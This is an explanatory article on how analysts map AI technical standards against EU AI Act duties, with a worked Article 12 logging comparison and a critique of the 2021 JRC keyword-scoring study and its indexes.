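# Gap analyses of AI standards against legal requirements and frontier risks

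## AI standards, legal duties and what a gap analysis compares

A gap analysis of AI standards compares a set of technical documents with a list of requirements drawn from a law, such as the European Union's AI Act, or from a catalogue of risks. For each requirement, the analyst looks for clauses in existing or draft standards that address it and records them in a table called a mapping. The mapping becomes a gap analysis once the analyst also judges what is missing from the standards or too weak to use.

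A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on requirements, methods or advice for a product, process or organisation. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. Normative text sets requirements, usually with the verb "shall", that an assessor can check. Informative text explains or advises, and some documents contain only advice. A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible, which reviews take place and what records are kept, while a product standard covers the product itself. The distinction matters for AI because a company can run its reviews well and still sell a face recognition system that fails on people with dark skin.

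### Who writes AI standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also publishes standards, several of them on ethics in system design. European law recognises three standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. ETSI, which comes from telecommunications, works mainly on the security of AI. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes it as the largest committee structure anyone in the standards community has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency whose best-known AI document is a voluntary framework.

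Apart from NIST, these are private organisations. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, explain that experts get into the European and international committees by joining a national standards body, paying a membership fee (usually covered by their employer) and then asking for a seat in a working group. Industry is the largest group of participants in ISO, which brings in people who know how the products work but also lets companies steer the text towards their preferences.

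Under long-standing agreements, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards, CEN from ISO and CENELEC from IEC. According to Gornet and Maxwell, almost 33% of CEN's publications and 73% of CENELEC's originate this way. A gap in an ISO document may therefore become a gap in a European standard. For the AI Act, however, the Commission has limited adoption to international standards whose definitions and objectives fit the Act.

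### From legal duty to presumption of conformity

EU product law has split the work between legislators and standards bodies since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach. Legislators write "essential requirements" into the law, and standards bodies work out the technical means of meeting them. For instance, the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. A system is high-risk if it serves a use listed in the Act, such as hiring or law enforcement, or forms part of a regulated product.

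The chain from duty to legal benefit starts with a standardisation request, the Commission's formal order to the European standards bodies. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a request for the AI Act in May 2023 and a revised one in June 2025. The revised request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten areas for standards. Where applicable, the drafts must include objectively verifiable criteria and test methods. They must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and which need not include research still at the experimental stage. An analyst who treats the omission of such research as a gap is therefore applying a stricter test than the Commission's.

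JTC 21 then drafts the standards by consensus. European Commission officials sit in the committee as counsellors without a vote. They explain the law and warn of problems early, but they do not write the text. The Commission counted seven such officials in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who was examining a complaint about transparency in AI standard-setting.

Each harmonised standard must include an Annex Z, in which the drafters show which clauses correspond to which requirements of the Act and state which requirements the standard covers only partly or not at all. If a clause only refers to another standard, the drafters may not claim that it covers what the other standard covers. Annex Z is the obvious starting point for anyone checking the drafters' work.

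The Commission then assesses the finished standard against the Act and the request. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat a product that follows the standard as meeting the requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. Member states and the European Parliament can still object after citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

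So far only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has been both adopted and cited. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and its citation followed on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the standard "changes everything". It does give companies a much clearer way to meet the quality management requirements, but a provider that follows it still has to show by other means that its system is accurate and that a human can override it.

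### What a provider loses when a standard has a gap

The European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024) limits the presumption of conformity "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the cited standard on data has clauses on completeness but none on measuring bias. The company must still examine its data for bias. It can point to the standard to show that it meets the completeness requirement, and an authority that disagrees has to disprove conformity. But for bias the company must choose its own method, document why the method satisfies the Act, and defend that choice if challenged.

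The freedom to ignore harmonised standards is partly theoretical. Gornet and Maxwell cite the 2012 *Fra.Bo* case, which showed that a standard can be mandatory in practice because other ways of proving compliance take more time and money. They add that providers of certain high-risk systems may assess their own product if they apply harmonised standards, but otherwise need an outside assessor. In the Act as adopted in 2024, this choice mainly concerns biometric systems.

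When standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which are technical rules it issues itself. Under Recital 121 of the Act, it should first consider whether a delay is due to the technical complexity of the standard, so a gap does not automatically lead to common specifications.

Standards bodies may be unable to fill some gaps. The AI Act is the first EU law to apply this product-safety approach to fundamental rights, and Gornet and Maxwell argue that no technical standard can certify respect for rights, because a judge has to decide in context whether a right was violated. If they are right, an analyst who faults a standard for lacking a numerical limit on discrimination is asking engineers to decide what only a court can. Their objection applies less to standards that prescribe a procedure, such as how to look for affected groups, what to measure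 and what evidence to keep. A provider can follow such a procedure and an assessor can check it, but this does not guarantee that a court will find no violation.

### The duties against which analysts map standards

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, has set out what it expects standards to contain for most of these duties. The table draws on the articles of the Act, the Commission's request and the JRC's October 2024 policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*.

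| Article | Duty | What standards should settle | Standards requested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Steps of the process; criteria for testing whether measures against risk work | Yes |
| 10 | Govern data and ensure its quality, including checks for bias | How to choose and justify quality measures; how to assess representativeness, correctness and completeness | Yes |
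| 11 | Keep technical documentation | Content of the documentation | No separate standard; other standards must cover it, especially on quality management |
| 12 | Build in automatic logging | A minimum set of logged items, such as timestamps and versions; how to plan and test logging | Yes |
| 13 | Give deployers the information they need to use the system | Content and form of information on capabilities, limits and risks | Yes |
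| 14 | Enable effective human oversight | How to select oversight measures and test them, with people where necessary | Yes |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Choice of metrics and thresholds; test conditions; defences against attacks such as data poisoning | Yes, in three separate areas |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | Processes for compliance across the product's life, including monitoring after sale | Yes |
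| 43 | Undergo conformity assessment | Procedures for self-assessment and outside assessment; competence of assessors | Yes |
| 53 | For general-purpose models: keep documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of training content | Nothing specified yet | No |
| 55 | For models with systemic risk: evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Nothing specified yet | No |

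Articles 9 to 15 set out the essential requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 8 sets out the general duty to comply with them in light of the system's purpose and the state of the art. Some of these requirements are easy to misread when building a mapping. For example, "accuracy" in the Commission's request means a system's ability to perform the task its makers designed it for, and statistical accuracy is only one measure of that. A standard that consists mostly of formulas for error rates may therefore cover a small part of the duty.

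The last two rows concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable of these models. The standardisation request covers high-risk systems and excludes the duties on general-purpose models. The JRC adds that the requested standards should also work for a high-risk system that contains a general-purpose model.

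Article 40 would also allow a presumption of conformity for general-purpose models, including the most capable ones. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date, reports that the Commission had requested no standards for these models by October 2026. Providers instead have a voluntary Code of Practice, which carries no such presumption. Their duties already apply, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission would enforce them from 2 August 2026, whereas the high-risk rules now start to apply only in December 2027.

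### The documents analysts map most often

Most published mappings cover documents that predate the AI Act or were written for other purposes. Four of these documents appear repeatedly.

ISO 31000 is ISO's risk management guideline for any organisation and any kind of risk. It describes a cycle of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, and defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The AI Act instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

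ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO 31000 to AI. It follows the older guideline's structure and adds AI-specific objectives, risk sources and life cycle stages. Like ISO 31000, it consists of guidance, and the JRC states that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot be used for the presumption of conformity.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is a management system standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It contains requirements, so auditors can certify an organisation against it. In its published answers on AI standards, the European Commission cites it as an example of a poor fit because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard. The JRC agrees that the objectives do not match but thinks some of the clauses are worth reusing.

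The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, build or use AI. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function is divided into short statements of outcomes, which makes the framework easy to put into a table and leaves the choice of methods largely to the user.

### Who publishes gap analyses, and for whom

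The JRC writes mainly for the people drafting European standards. Its 2024 brief is meant to help them align their texts with the Act, although a disclaimer says its views are not necessarily the Commission's. The Commission also does this work in private. In February 2025, about a dozen officials, some from the JRC, reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the Act. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, writes about security standards for policymakers and standards bodies. Academic groups compare standards with legal duties, while AI safety organisations more often start from catastrophic risks and write for developers and governments.

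Companies need more practical guidance on which document to follow for which article. Smith built a public online tool that links the planned standards to the Act's requirements. It is meant for implementers and market surveillance authorities. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) start from the difficulties AI providers face and address their recommendations to policymakers. Two of the three work for CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, which is relevant when weighing their proposals.

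These authors also differed in their access to the texts. The JRC could read drafts that most outsiders could not. Smith recalls that, until the first drafts went out for public comment, getting a clear picture of the work required sitting on the committee or patiently reading meeting minutes. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to secure more openness from the bodies that write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

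## Setting up a mapping: requirements, documents and kinds of gap

Two analysts can map the same standard to the same law and reach opposite results because they built their tables differently. Before scoring anything, an analyst has to decide which version of the law to use, how finely to divide it, which documents to compare with it and what counts as a gap.

### The version of the law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the adopted text appeared in July 2024, and lawmakers amended it in 2026. The big advantage of working from a proposal is that standards bodies can act on the findings before the law applies. The Commission's own 2021 study, which scored standards by matching keywords, used the proposal because there was no adopted text yet.

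The drawback of working from a draft is that terms change. *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis, 2024) used a draft of the Act that had "user" where the final text has "deployer", meaning an organisation that uses an AI system. It also listed "risk" as a term the draft left undefined, but the final Act defines it. An analyst who relies on such a draft may report a gap that lawmakers have since closed.

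The amended Act is the only sensible choice for anyone who has to comply, and the table should also show when each duty starts to apply. For example, the record-keeping duty starts in December 2027 only for the high-risk uses listed in the Act. For AI in regulated products, it starts on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

### The unit of comparison

A table with one row per article fits on a page and helps a reader find the right standard quickly. It suits a committee planning its work, but a single "yes" can hide several unmet duties. A table with one row per paragraph follows the law's own numbering, so two analysts will at least start with the same rows, but a paragraph often contains several duties.

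The finest unit is the single duty, which Hernandez and colleagues define as an indivisible requirement involving named actors, activities or things. They extracted 118 of these from the draft Act's rules for providers of high-risk systems. A provider needs this level of detail to know what work remains. But it makes the table long, and splitting a legal sentence already involves interpreting it.

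The choice of unit also affects any total. If an analyst reports coverage as a percentage of rows, an article split into nine duties counts nine times as much as an article left whole.

### Published or draft, binding or advisory

An analyst who includes only harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal will have an almost empty table, containing only EN 18286. Adding published international standards fills more cells, but most of these documents were written for other purposes. Drafts show what is coming and can still be corrected. Findings about a draft go out of date with the next version, so the table needs to record each draft's version and date.

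Whether to include purely advisory documents depends on the question the mapping is meant to answer. They do not belong in a table about the presumption of conformity, but a company designing its first risk process may learn a lot from them, and the analyst can list them in a separate column.

Hernandez and colleagues identify requirements by looking for clauses with "shall" or "shall not". This is quick and repeatable, but it misses definitions, which can contain much of the meaning. For example, it would miss the definition of traceability, and its note on Article 12, in iTeh's *prEN 18229-1*, a shop listing with text from the draft European logging standard. Under that note, the logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose and matched the version placed on the market.

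Standards also refer to one another. The European logging draft makes three other documents part of its own requirements, including ISO/IEC 24970, the international draft on AI logging. An analyst can judge the European draft alone, which matches the Annex Z rule on references to other standards, or together with those three documents, which is closer to what a provider will have to do.

### Five kinds of gap

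The table defines the five kinds of gap. The first three examples come from iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, which reproduces text from the international logging draft. The last example is hypothetical.

| Kind of gap | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing subject | No clause addresses the duty | The draft's general requirements omit "substantial modification", an unplanned change to a system that affects its compliance or purpose; Article 12 names it |
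| Too little detail | A clause addresses the duty but gives no usable method or threshold | Timestamps must be as accurate "as appropriate", with no figure and no method for choosing one |
| Recommendation where a requirement is needed | The standard has "should" where the law has "shall" | Log entries "should" carry a timestamp |
| Wrong object | The standard protects or examines something other than what the law protects | A risk standard deals with threats to a company's objectives, while the Act deals with harm to people |
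| Outdated technology | The standard fits older systems but not those now in use | A logging standard that expects one output per input would miss most steps of an AI agent that runs other programs for hours |

Distinguishing the kinds of gap is useful because they need different remedies. A committee can turn a recommendation into a requirement by changing a verb, if its members agree. A missing subject needs a new clause, and a wrong object may need a new standard.

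Of these kinds of gap, "too little detail" is the easiest to allege, but it is also the hardest to prove. In her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), which includes interviews with JTC 21 experts, Gornet argues that standards organisations keep their standards general to avoid hard value choices. She would prefer standards for specific uses. But a standard for all AI systems can hardly set one figure for every use. Hernandez and colleagues give the example of a voice recognition system that misunderstands some accents, where the acceptable risk may differ between dispatching ambulances and assessing primary school pupils.

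A fair test is therefore whether the standard specifies how the provider should arrive at a figure and what evidence to keep. The timestamp clause meets one of these two conditions. A separate clause requires the provider to explain and justify the accuracy it chose, so an assessor at least has something to check.

### An illustration: Article 12 beside two logging drafts

Neither logging standard, the international ISO/IEC 24970 or the European prEN 18229-1, is finished. National members of ISO and IEC voted on ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists the international text as a final draft. According to its listings, CEN plans to publish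 both in Europe in mid-2027.

Smith describes a deliberate division of labour under the Vienna Agreement, which has governed cooperation between ISO and CEN since 1991. The international standard supplies the technical specification, and the European one connects it to the Act.

Article 12 has three sentences with "shall", one in each paragraph. The first requires automatic recording of events. The second covers events relevant to four purposes, and the third lists four items that remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd, must log. Counting the first requirement, each purpose and each item separately gives nine duties. The second paragraph also mentions a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. An analyst who reads this as an aim would add no row for it, but the European draft makes it a separate task for the provider, and an analyst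 who agrees would count ten duties.

The table below compares the nine duties with the general and design requirements in clauses 5 and 6 of the November 2025 text of ISO/IEC 24970. The last column gives the matching clauses of the European draft.

| Duty in Article 12 | ISO/IEC 24970 draft, clauses 5 and 6 | Result for ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Record events automatically over the system's lifetime | 5.7.2 requires recording, but 5.5 also allows for manual logging | Partly covered | 5.2.1 |
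| (2)(a) Log events that help identify situations presenting a risk | 5.7.2, with risk "according to the risk management process" | Partly covered | 5.2.1, 5.5.2, 5.5.3 |
| (2)(a) Log events that help identify a substantial modification | None | Missing | 5.2.1, 5.5.4 |
| (2)(b) Support the provider's monitoring after sale | 5.7.2 requires support for monitoring until the system's retirement | Covered | 5.2.1, 5.5.5 |
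| (2)(c) Support monitoring by deployers | 5.7.2 requires support for monitoring but does not name deployers | Partly covered | 5.2.1, 5.5.6 |
| (3)(a) Biometric: log the start and end of each use | 6.2 recommends timestamps | Recommendation only | 5.6.2 |
| (3)(b) Biometric: log the reference database searched | None | Missing | 5.6.3 |
| (3)(c) Biometric: log input data that led to a match | 6.1 requires logging of inputs relevant to detecting events | Partly covered | 5.6.4 |
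| (3)(d) Biometric: identify the people who verified the result | None | Missing | 5.6.5 |

At article level, the table has only one row, which matches Article 12 with an entire standard on logging, and most analysts would mark it as covered. At paragraph level, all three rows would be marked "partly covered". At duty level, ISO/IEC 24970 fully covers one of the nine duties, partly covers four, includes only a recommendation for one and omits three. The four biometric duties do not apply to a company that sells hiring software. Of the five that remain, one is covered, three are partly covered and one is missing.

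Several of these verdicts are open to argument, including the one on risk. ISO/IEC 24970 ties logged events to the provider's own risk management process, whereas Article 12 refers to the Act's legal concept of a system presenting a risk. According to a note in the European draft, the provider has not necessarily identified such risks before selling the system, so a provider that logs only events related to its own list of risks could miss them. Another analyst might answer that a good process keeps updating the list, and mark the duty as covered.

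A full mapping would also check clauses 7 to 9, which cover logging triggers, the information to log, and storage. If clause 8.1, titled "Required information", made timestamps compulsory, the verdict "recommendation only" would have to change. An analyst who stops at the first relevant clause can easily report a gap that a later clause fills.

The European draft has a clause for every duty, so it gets a full score at any level, but this doesn't show how thoroughly the clauses cover those duties. Clause 5.2.1 follows the wording of the Act so closely that it would score highly in any comparison of wording, even if it added nothing. Gornet warned in 2025 that the "AI trustworthiness framework", the series this draft belongs to, might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements.

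In places the draft does go further than Article 12. It requires providers to set a level of traceability based on the dangers they have identified. Where the harm would be irreversible, they must keep logs long enough for someone to identify and attribute it. Providers can plan storage around that rule, which they could not do with Article 12 alone.

### Mappings as an open knowledge graph

A table in a report is hard to reuse when the law or the standard changes. Hernandez and colleagues, computer scientists at Trinity College Dublin, tried to solve this with an open knowledge graph, a public network of linked items that people and software can search. They call their model the Trustworthy AI Requirements ontology, or TAIR.

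The encoding starts with the defined terms. Each becomes a "concept", which the analyst can link to others as broader, narrower or related. Clauses with "shall" become individual requirements, each linked to the concepts it mentions and to whoever must carry it out. A search for "top management", for instance, can then find the clauses that bind it.

A "lexical entry" is a word that a requirement uses but its own document does not define, so a definition from elsewhere may be needed. For example, the draft Act used "logs" without defining it. The ISO/IEC 24970 draft defines a log, so an analyst could now link the two and check whether the definition fits the legal duty.

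The 118 requirements come from Articles 8 to 13 and 15 to 23 of the draft Act, which leaves out Article 14 on human oversight. The graph links them to 46 defined concepts and 23 lexical entries. For the standards, the researchers used the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO's template for all its management system standards. The template supplies the general structure of ISO/IEC 42001 but not its AI-specific requirements, so the links cannot show how well that standard covers the Act.

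The researchers tested the graph with a program that looks for 32 common design errors, and it found only minor ones. This is evidence that the graph is well built, but not that any particular link is correct. The paper reports no comparison with the judgement of lawyers or standards experts. The method can flag a missing definition, or a standard that uses "should" where the Act uses "shall", but it cannot determine whether a linked clause is good enough for a given use. The researchers planned to repeat the extraction with the final Act.

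Language models can do much of the splitting and linking, but their speed makes an independent check more important. One way to measure a model's accuracy is to have two experts separately map the same sample of duties, record how often they agree, and compare the model's answers with theirs in the cells where they agree. The sample should include cells such as the one on risk in Article 12, where the wording matches but the legal meaning may differ.

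### Access to the texts

Anyone who wants to check the Article 12 table has to buy the drafts. DIN Media's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a listing in the German standards publisher's shop, prices the 56-page draft of ISO/IEC 24970 at €105.20. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the European draft at €90.50, which brings the total to almost €200 for one article of the Act. Outsiders cannot buy earlier working drafts, so they cannot check a mapping of them. Hernandez and colleagues concede that their approach cannot reach its full potential while harmonised standards remain behind paywalls.

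A dispute over access to standards has begun to change this. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards under EU rules on toys and chemicals. *Is it really all about the money*, a journal article on the case, explains that the Commission refused on the grounds that disclosure would harm CEN's commercial interests, specifically its copyright. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

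On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and annulled the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because harmonised standards form part of EU law owing to their legal effects (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys*, 2024).

The Court did not abolish copyright in standards. Because it decided the case on the public interest, it saw no need to examine the applicants' other ground of appeal. In *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024), CEN and CENELEC welcomed the fact that the Court had not followed its independent adviser, the Advocate General, who had proposed excluding harmonised standards from copyright.

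A mapping of an AI standard would be most useful while the standard is still a draft, but the judgment helps least at that stage. The court's reasoning rests on the legal effects of harmonised standards, and a draft has none yet. The judgment therefore supports a request for EN 18286 much better than one for the logging drafts.

Access to international standards is a further problem. In September 2024 the Commission granted access to some ISO and IEC standards, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Recours introduit le 6 décembre 2024* (2025). The two organisations asked the General Court to annul the decision. They argue, among other grounds listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), that the Commission failed to consult them and never assessed whether the public interest extends to international standards as opposed to harmonised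 ones. The distinction matters for logging because the European draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for part of its requirements, so a reader with free access to the European text alone would see only some of what a provider must do.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) names access to harmonised standards, and its effect on the use of international standards, among the problems behind the revision. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that dedicated repositories would give free access to standards developed under EU law. Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal. In the meantime, analysts can record the edition, clause number, verb and a short reason for each verdict, so that anyone who has the standard can check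 any single verdict.

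## Scoring standards by matching text: the Commission's 2021 study

The first large mapping of AI standards to the AI Act was *AI Standardisation Landscape* (Nativi and De Nigris, 2021). It compared standards with eight requirements in the Commission's proposal, which correspond to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 of the final Act. Nativi and De Nigris worked at the JRC and hoped to influence the plan for European standards. They wanted a less subjective procedure than asking experts which standards seemed relevant, so they gave each standard a numerical score. Readers can redo the arithmetic because they published their formulas and most of the intermediate scores, but some results differ from those printed.

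### From about 140 specifications to 22

Nativi and De Nigris first collected nearly 140 specifications from standards bodies' websites, existing roadmaps and experts. Some, such as standards on big data, were only loosely related to AI. They cut the list to about 90 by favouring documents that deal with the risks of AI, apply across sectors and give instructions for implementation rather than general vocabulary. They left out biometrics, on which ISO already had many standards.

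They then assigned these 90 or so documents to the requirements, mainly on the basis of abstracts, and drew on comments from standards bodies. Where experts disagreed, they kept every assignment in the table. Such a table is a reasonable way to find candidate standards, but it doesn't show which part of a requirement a standard addresses, or how thoroughly.

The researchers read 22 documents in full: 16 from ISO and IEC, and six from the ETSI group on securing AI. They picked the most promising documents whose text they could get. They left standards from IEEE and ITU-T, the telecommunications standards arm of a UN agency, for a later study. A "gap" in the results therefore means that none of these 22 documents covers the point, though a standard outside the sample might.

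The study's table based on abstracts lists no ISO/IEC standard for human oversight. After reading the full texts, the researchers gave three ISO/IEC standards a perfect score for it. The full text is better evidence of what a standard contains, because an abstract leaves out a great deal. But a long document on managing AI will almost certainly discuss human oversight somewhere, which is all the scoring rule requires.

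### Seven steps from legal text to gaps

The full-text analysis had seven steps:

1. Rewrite the eight requirements as a structured list of 24 sub-requirements.
2. Draw up a list of keywords for each requirement, and add technical terms that the law does not use.
3. Run a program that finds the keywords in each standard, takes account of their position and of which ones occur together, and returns them with the surrounding text.
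4. Have experts read the standard and judge whether the matches really bear on the requirement.
5. Calculate an "operationalisation index" from the matches that remain.
6. Combine that index with other features of the standard into a "suitability index".
7. Look for requirements and sub-requirements with low scores or none, and report them as gaps.

The restructuring in step 1 was coarse. Hernandez and colleagues later extracted 118 requirements from a similar portion of the draft Act. In the Commission's study, one sub-requirement on quality management combines thirteen elements, including a compliance strategy, data management and the reporting of serious incidents. Record-keeping has two sub-requirements, one for automatic logging in general and one for the items that only remote biometric identification systems must log.

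The results also omit one of the 24 sub-requirements. It covers systems that keep learning after sale and may learn from their own outputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. The study lists this sub-requirement, but the results table has no column for it, and the scores for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity only make sense if the researchers divided by two instead of three. The study therefore does not show whether any standard deals with feedback loops.

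The keywords for record-keeping are "record", "log", "monitor", "control", "data provenance", "input" and "database". Words such as "control" and "input" appear in almost any technical document, so the program must have returned many irrelevant passages for the experts to discard. It could also miss relevant passages, which is harder to notice. For example, the transparency list contains "transparence", and an exact search for that word would not find "transparency". An expert can catch a missed passage only by reading the whole standard, not just the program's matches.

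### The operationalisation index

Nativi and De Nigris define operationalisation as turning abstract concepts into measurable observations. Their index starts from a yes-or-no judgement. For a standard *s* and a sub-requirement *l*:

θ(*s*, *l*) = 1 if *s* contains any relevant text on *l*, and 0 if it contains none

The score for a requirement *k* is the average over its *n* sub-requirements:

O(*s*, *k*) = (θ(*s*, 1) + θ(*s*, 2) + … + θ(*s*, *n*)) / *n*

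The total for the standard is an average over requirements, but it includes only those on which the standard scores above zero. If there are *c* of these:

O(*s*) = (O(*s*, 1) + O(*s*, 2) + … + O(*s*, 8)) / *c*

All of these numbers lie between 0 and 1. The researchers call a requirement score "high" from 0.5 and "very high" from 0.7.

The draft of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, shows how this works. It was still at an early drafting stage in 2021.

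| Requirement | Sub-requirements with relevant text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data governance | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Technical documentation | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Record-keeping | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Transparency | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Human oversight | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Risk management | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Quality management | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |

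The seven scores above zero add up to 5.58. Dividing by seven gives just under 0.80, which the study reports as 0.79. This is the highest total of all 22 documents, yet a 2024 JRC brief that De Nigris co-wrote described the standard as not aligned with the Act in objectives and approach. Dividing by all eight requirements would have given 0.70. Because the formula leaves out zero scores, the standard's total is not reduced for having nothing on record-keeping.

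### Why covering more can lower the total

The researchers chose this divisor because they did not want to penalise standards that are relevant to only some of the requirements, and they did not expect any one standard to cover them all. This is fair to specialised documents, since a standard on testing neural networks is no worse for lacking a clause on quality management.

The totals become a problem when they are used to rank documents. The table compares the published totals of five documents with the totals they would have if the sum were always divided by eight.

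| Document | Requirements above zero | Sum of scores | Published total | Sum divided by eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management system | 7 | 5.58 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| ISO/IEC 38507, governance of AI use | 5 | 3.83 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| ISO/IEC 23894, AI risk management | 8 | 5.33 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| ETSI GR SAI 003, security testing of AI | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| ISO/IEC 5259-3, data quality management | 4 | 1.91 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

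ETSI GR SAI 003 has only one score, 0.5 for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so its total is also 0.5. ISO/IEC 5259-3 has a perfect score on quality management, 0.5 on data, and low scores on transparency and risk management. The low scores pull its total, which is an average, down to 0.48, so it ranks below the ETSI report. If its drafters deleted everything about data, transparency and risk, its total would rise to 1. Nativi and De Nigris called ISO/IEC 5259-3 an outlier but kept the formula.

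The ranking of ISO/IEC 38507 above ISO/IEC 23894, by 0.76 to 0.66, is worse. ISO/IEC 23894 scores at least as high on every requirement, and it scores 0.5 on technical documentation, on record-keeping, and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, where ISO/IEC 38507 has nothing. A standard that scores as high or higher on every requirement should not rank lower overall, whatever the total is meant to measure.

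Dividing by eight would fix this, but it would bring back the bias the researchers wanted to avoid, since a narrow standard could never score well. An analyst can instead omit the total and show the eight scores side by side. The researchers published these scores, with a separate diagram for each requirement. A company looking for a standard on data will learn more from them than from the ranking.

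### The suitability index and its weights

A standard can match the law closely and still be of little use to a company because it is years from publication. The suitability index is meant to account for this by adding four features to the operationalisation total: how widely the standard applies across sectors and technologies, whether there are ways to check compliance, its document type, and how far drafting has progressed.

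S = (w₁ × O + w₂ × generality + w₃ × compliance + w₄ × type + w₅ × maturity) / *m*

The weights w₁ to w₅ are supposed to lie between 0 and 1. The study does not state the value of *m*, a normalisation factor. If the operationalisation total is zero, suitability is zero too.

Nativi and De Nigris used two sets of weights. One represents the people who implement the law, who can wait for drafts to mature and so care most about a standard's content. This set gives the operationalisation total a weight of 1. The other four weights, in the order of the formula, are 0.175, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.075. All are within the stated bounds.

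The other set represents AI developers, who need a finished standard now. The weight on the operationalisation total is again 1. The researchers write the other weights as 0.7/0.25, 0.5/0.25, 1/0.25 and 0.3/0.25, which come to 2.8, 2, 4 and 1.2, all above the upper limit of 1. The study describes these weights as four times those in the first set, but they are sixteen times as large.

The most likely explanation is an error in the divisor. Without the division by 0.25, the weights would be 0.7, 0.5, 1 and 0.3, which are within the limit and exactly four times the first set. Readers cannot tell which weights the study used, because it plots the suitability indexes without listing their values.

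The study scores compliance in steps of one third. With the printed developer weights, each step adds 0.67 to the sum before normalisation. That is more than the 0.54 gap between the highest operationalisation total (0.79, for ISO/IEC 42001) and the lowest above zero (0.25). A developer who relied on such a ranking would mostly be choosing by document type and compliance tools, and hardly at all by what the standard contains.

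Of the four features, document type has the largest weight in both sets and maturity has the smallest, even though maturity is supposedly the developers' main concern. The researchers found that almost the same standards had high suitability under either set, and took this as a sign that those standards matter from any viewpoint. This is weak evidence because the four features have the same relative weights in both sets. A better test would also have changed those relative weights, for example by giving maturity the largest weight.

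### Core standards and reported gaps

Nativi and De Nigris drew up one list of nine standards with a very high score on at least one requirement, and another list of nine with good suitability under both sets of weights. Six standards were on both lists, and the researchers called these the core standards:

- ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well machine learning systems classify things
- ISO/IEC 5338, on the processes of an AI system's life cycle
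- ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management
- ISO/IEC TR 24027, on bias in AI systems
- ISO/IEC 38507, on what the use of AI means for an organisation's governing body
- ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems

All six were unfinished, so the scores apply to the drafts of 2021 and not to the standards that companies can buy today.

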